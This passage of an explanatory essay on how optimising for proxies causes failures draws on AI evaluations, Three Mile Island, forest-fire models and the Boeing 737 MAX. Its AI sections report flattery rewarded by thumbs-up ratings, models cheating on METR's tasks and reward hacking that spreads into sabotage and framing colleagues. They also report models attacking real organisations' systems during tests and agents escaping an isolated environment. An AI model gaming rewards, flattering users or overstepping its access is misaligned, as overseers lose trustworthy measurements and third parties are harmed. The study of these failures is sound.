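OpenAI also relied on misleading proxies when it decided to release the model. The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured flattery, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the evaluation and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check because it was partly based on thumbs-up ratings, which were also used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in both.

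### A score that depends on how cheating counts

Models also cheat on tests of their abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up (METR, 2026). The time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

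| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but counting it as success gives credit for finding loopholes. The measure had other weaknesses. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

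The result shows that a proxy can fail even if nobody trained the model on that test. It doesn't show which part of training produced the habit, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

METR also found it reassuring that much of the misbehaviour was easy to see. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, it approved of OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning. If developers penalised every suspicious thought, clean reasoning would become a target and might stop being evidence of good behaviour. The policy works like an exam with no reward attached. (OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

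### Whether cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study in which it trained models on programming tasks with loopholes. The models that learned to exploit the loopholes also behaved badly elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because training on a narrow fault leads to much broader ones.

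If this finding holds generally, a faulty proxy could cause harm far from the task it was meant to measure. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with openly available models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one version, the researchers first trained the models on invented documents that described the loopholes. The four runs that then learned to cheat misbehaved in 5.7 to 12.8 per cent of cases on average. Most of this misbehaviour came from one test, in which a model could gain a larger role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Rates on that test ranged from 15 to 65 per cent.

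Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in another model, Llama-3.3-70B. Misbehaviour increased as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as much but behaved about as well in other situations as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such instructions, so this remedy may not work for every model.

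Where it does work, the reward and the cheating stay the same while most of the wider harm disappears, so pressure on a proxy can't be the whole explanation. Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn to associate cheating with bad character from their initial training text, and that training them to cheat brings out other bad behaviour. They tried to break this link before the model learned to cheat by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that praised reward hacking. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

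### AI failures with other causes

A model can fail even if its reward is correct. Maier and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature. If most of the insects sit on leaves, the program may learn to look for leaves and miss an insect on a tablecloth. More varied photographs would help, but a different reward would not.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models were instructed to attack a fictional target and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six such runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed.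 The oldest of the three models recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Another suspected this but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped once it had evidence that its target was real.

Anthropic describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test set-up rather than in what the models were trying to do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that description, but others partly support it. OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents in tests with Irregular, and a spokesperson for Irregular called the cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). However, Irregular's chief executive said that the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways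 (The Indian Express, *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*).

Both causes seem to have been necessary. A properly sealed network would have prevented all six runs, even if the models had pursued the target just as persistently. A model that stopped at the first sign of a real system would have done less damage on an open network. Fixing the network is the easier way to prevent a repeat.

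In an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR's investigation in August concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. This is harder to blame on the set-up and looks much more like a product of training on scores, but the cause has not been established. METR has called for investigations into whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder.

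Benchmarks can also fail for several reasons at once. SWE-bench Verified measures programming ability with 500 real software problems and a set of tests for each. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

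These faults push scores in opposite directions. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could fail those 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, while a model that remembered a published solution could pass without being able to solve the problem. The faulty tests are an open failure, since they were wrong before anyone competed on them. Exposure to published solutions is harder to classify, because competition for high scores gives companies less reason to keep benchmark problems out of their training data, but public problems can also end up there by accident.

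### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that combine two features will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't easily follow. *Tight coupling* means the system has so little slack that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

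Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve on the reactor opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Another reading suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

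The light was a poor proxy for the valve's position from the day it was installed. Nobody earned anything by making it go out, so this was an open failure. Optimisation pressure can contribute to such accidents when an owner saves money by removing spare capacity or delaying repairs. But a nuclear reactor is tightly coupled for physical reasons, regardless of who owns it or what incentives they have.

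Perrow's theory has a weakness similar to that of the proxy account. A system's complexity and coupling are hard to rate before an accident but easy to find afterwards. Researchers also found that crews on American aircraft carriers ran a complex, tightly coupled system with remarkably few accidents. Perrow himself thought most accidents had more ordinary causes, such as a broken part.

### Systems tuned for expected shocks

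*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), by the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle, gives optimisation a larger role in failure. In one of its models, a designer plants trees on a grid where sparks are more likely to land in some places than in others, leaving gaps as firebreaks to save as much timber as possible. The forest loses little timber to the expected sparks, but can lose an enormous amount if sparks land elsewhere or a firebreak has a flaw.

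A smaller example shows why. A forester has 10 kilometres of firebreak to divide between two woods. The northern wood has 16 fires a decade and the southern one has 1. The number of hectares each fire burns is 100 divided by the kilometres of firebreak in that wood. The table shows how many hectares burn in a decade, first with these numbers of fires and then with the numbers swapped between the woods.

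| Firebreak, north and south | Expected pattern | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km and 5 km | 340 | 340 |
| 7 km and 3 km | 262 | 548 |
| 8 km and 2 km | 250 | 813 |

The last row is the best plan for the expected fires, but by far the worst if the pattern reverses. The middle row gives up only 12 hectares a decade under expected conditions and saves 265 if the pattern reverses. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer similarly found in 2002 that, in a version of Carlson and Doyle's model, a slightly risk-averse designer could avoid the largest losses while giving up little average yield.

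The damage comes from directing nearly all the protection at one kind of shock, which is different from proxy failure. The forester measured burnt woodland, which is what mattered, and the plan did not cause the fires to move. One could call past fires a proxy for future ones, which would make this another case of overfitting, but then the proxy fails because the world changed, not because anyone exploited it.

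Carlson and Doyle therefore support the broad claim about optimisation pressure better than the narrower claim about proxies. In their model, optimising harder makes a system more fragile, and keeping some slack makes it less fragile. This remedy differs from the usual one for a bad target, which is to find a more accurate measure. Measuring last year's fires more accurately would not help if next year's fires started somewhere else.

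### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high.

The design error was fairly simple. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it. The US House transportation committee noted in its final report (2020) that an earlier version of MCAS, on a Boeing military tanker, used more than one sensor. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and called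 the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other alarms that a faulty sensor could set off.

Regulation failed separately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, and an international review found that the agency did not fully understand MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

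The House report also documents strong commercial pressure. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did safety checks for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

This pressure affected training most directly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training the MAX required. A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud. Training and experience could make a difference. The day before the Indonesian aircraft crashed, another crew met the same fault in it, switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. The Indonesian investigators also blamed a wrongly calibrated sensor and poor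 reporting of the earlier fault. In the Ethiopian case, the American and French agencies complained that the official report included too little about the crew's actions.

The decision about training fits the proxy account, because the FAA relied on Boeing's description of the aircraft and Boeing gained by making the changes sound small. The reliance on one sensor fits it less well, because no target rewarded Boeing for using one sensor instead of two, though haste may have made the error more likely or harder to catch. The error also doesn't fit Perrow's theory especially well, because engineers routinely look for faults that a single broken part can cause. Carlson and Doyle's model fits better, because MCAS protected the aircraft in a situation Boeing expected but made it vulnerable to a false reading.

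The MAX returned to service in the United States after Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and act only once each time the nose rose too high. Pilots also had to train in simulators. These changes were possible while Boeing competed with Airbus as hard as before. But Boeing still had other safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of its factory workers.

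### From trained models to institutions

In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) place AI systems beside hospitals, schools and Wells Fargo as examples of the same problem. One of their cases is a waiting-time target for emergency departments in English hospitals in the 2000s. Official figures showed that the departments saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but in a separate survey only 69 per cent of patients said they had been seen in that time. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

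The AI finding that applies best to human institutions is that a reward strengthens whatever earns it, including unintended shortcuts. The effect of the cheating examples may apply too. New employees who see colleagues get ahead by cheating may learn to do the same, much as newcomers copy the winners in Braganza's simulation. The rates do not apply, because a model can make thousands of attempts in a day and the algorithm changes it after each batch, whereas a school gets its results once a year.

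People also want things that the target does not reward, and they can challenge the target. A teacher can refuse to drill pupils, complain to the head or resign. A model might produce text that criticises its reward, but if its answers score well, training will reinforce them anyway.

Objections help only if somebody with authority acts on them. A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and OpenAI's testers had doubts about a GPT-4o update before its release. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would block future releases over such doubts even when the quantitative results were good. Thomas and Uminsky similarly recommend combining several measures with accounts from the people affected. This advice is sensible, but some doubts will be mistaken, and acting on them will delay a good product. A company could find out how often its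 testers' doubts are mistaken by recording them before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.
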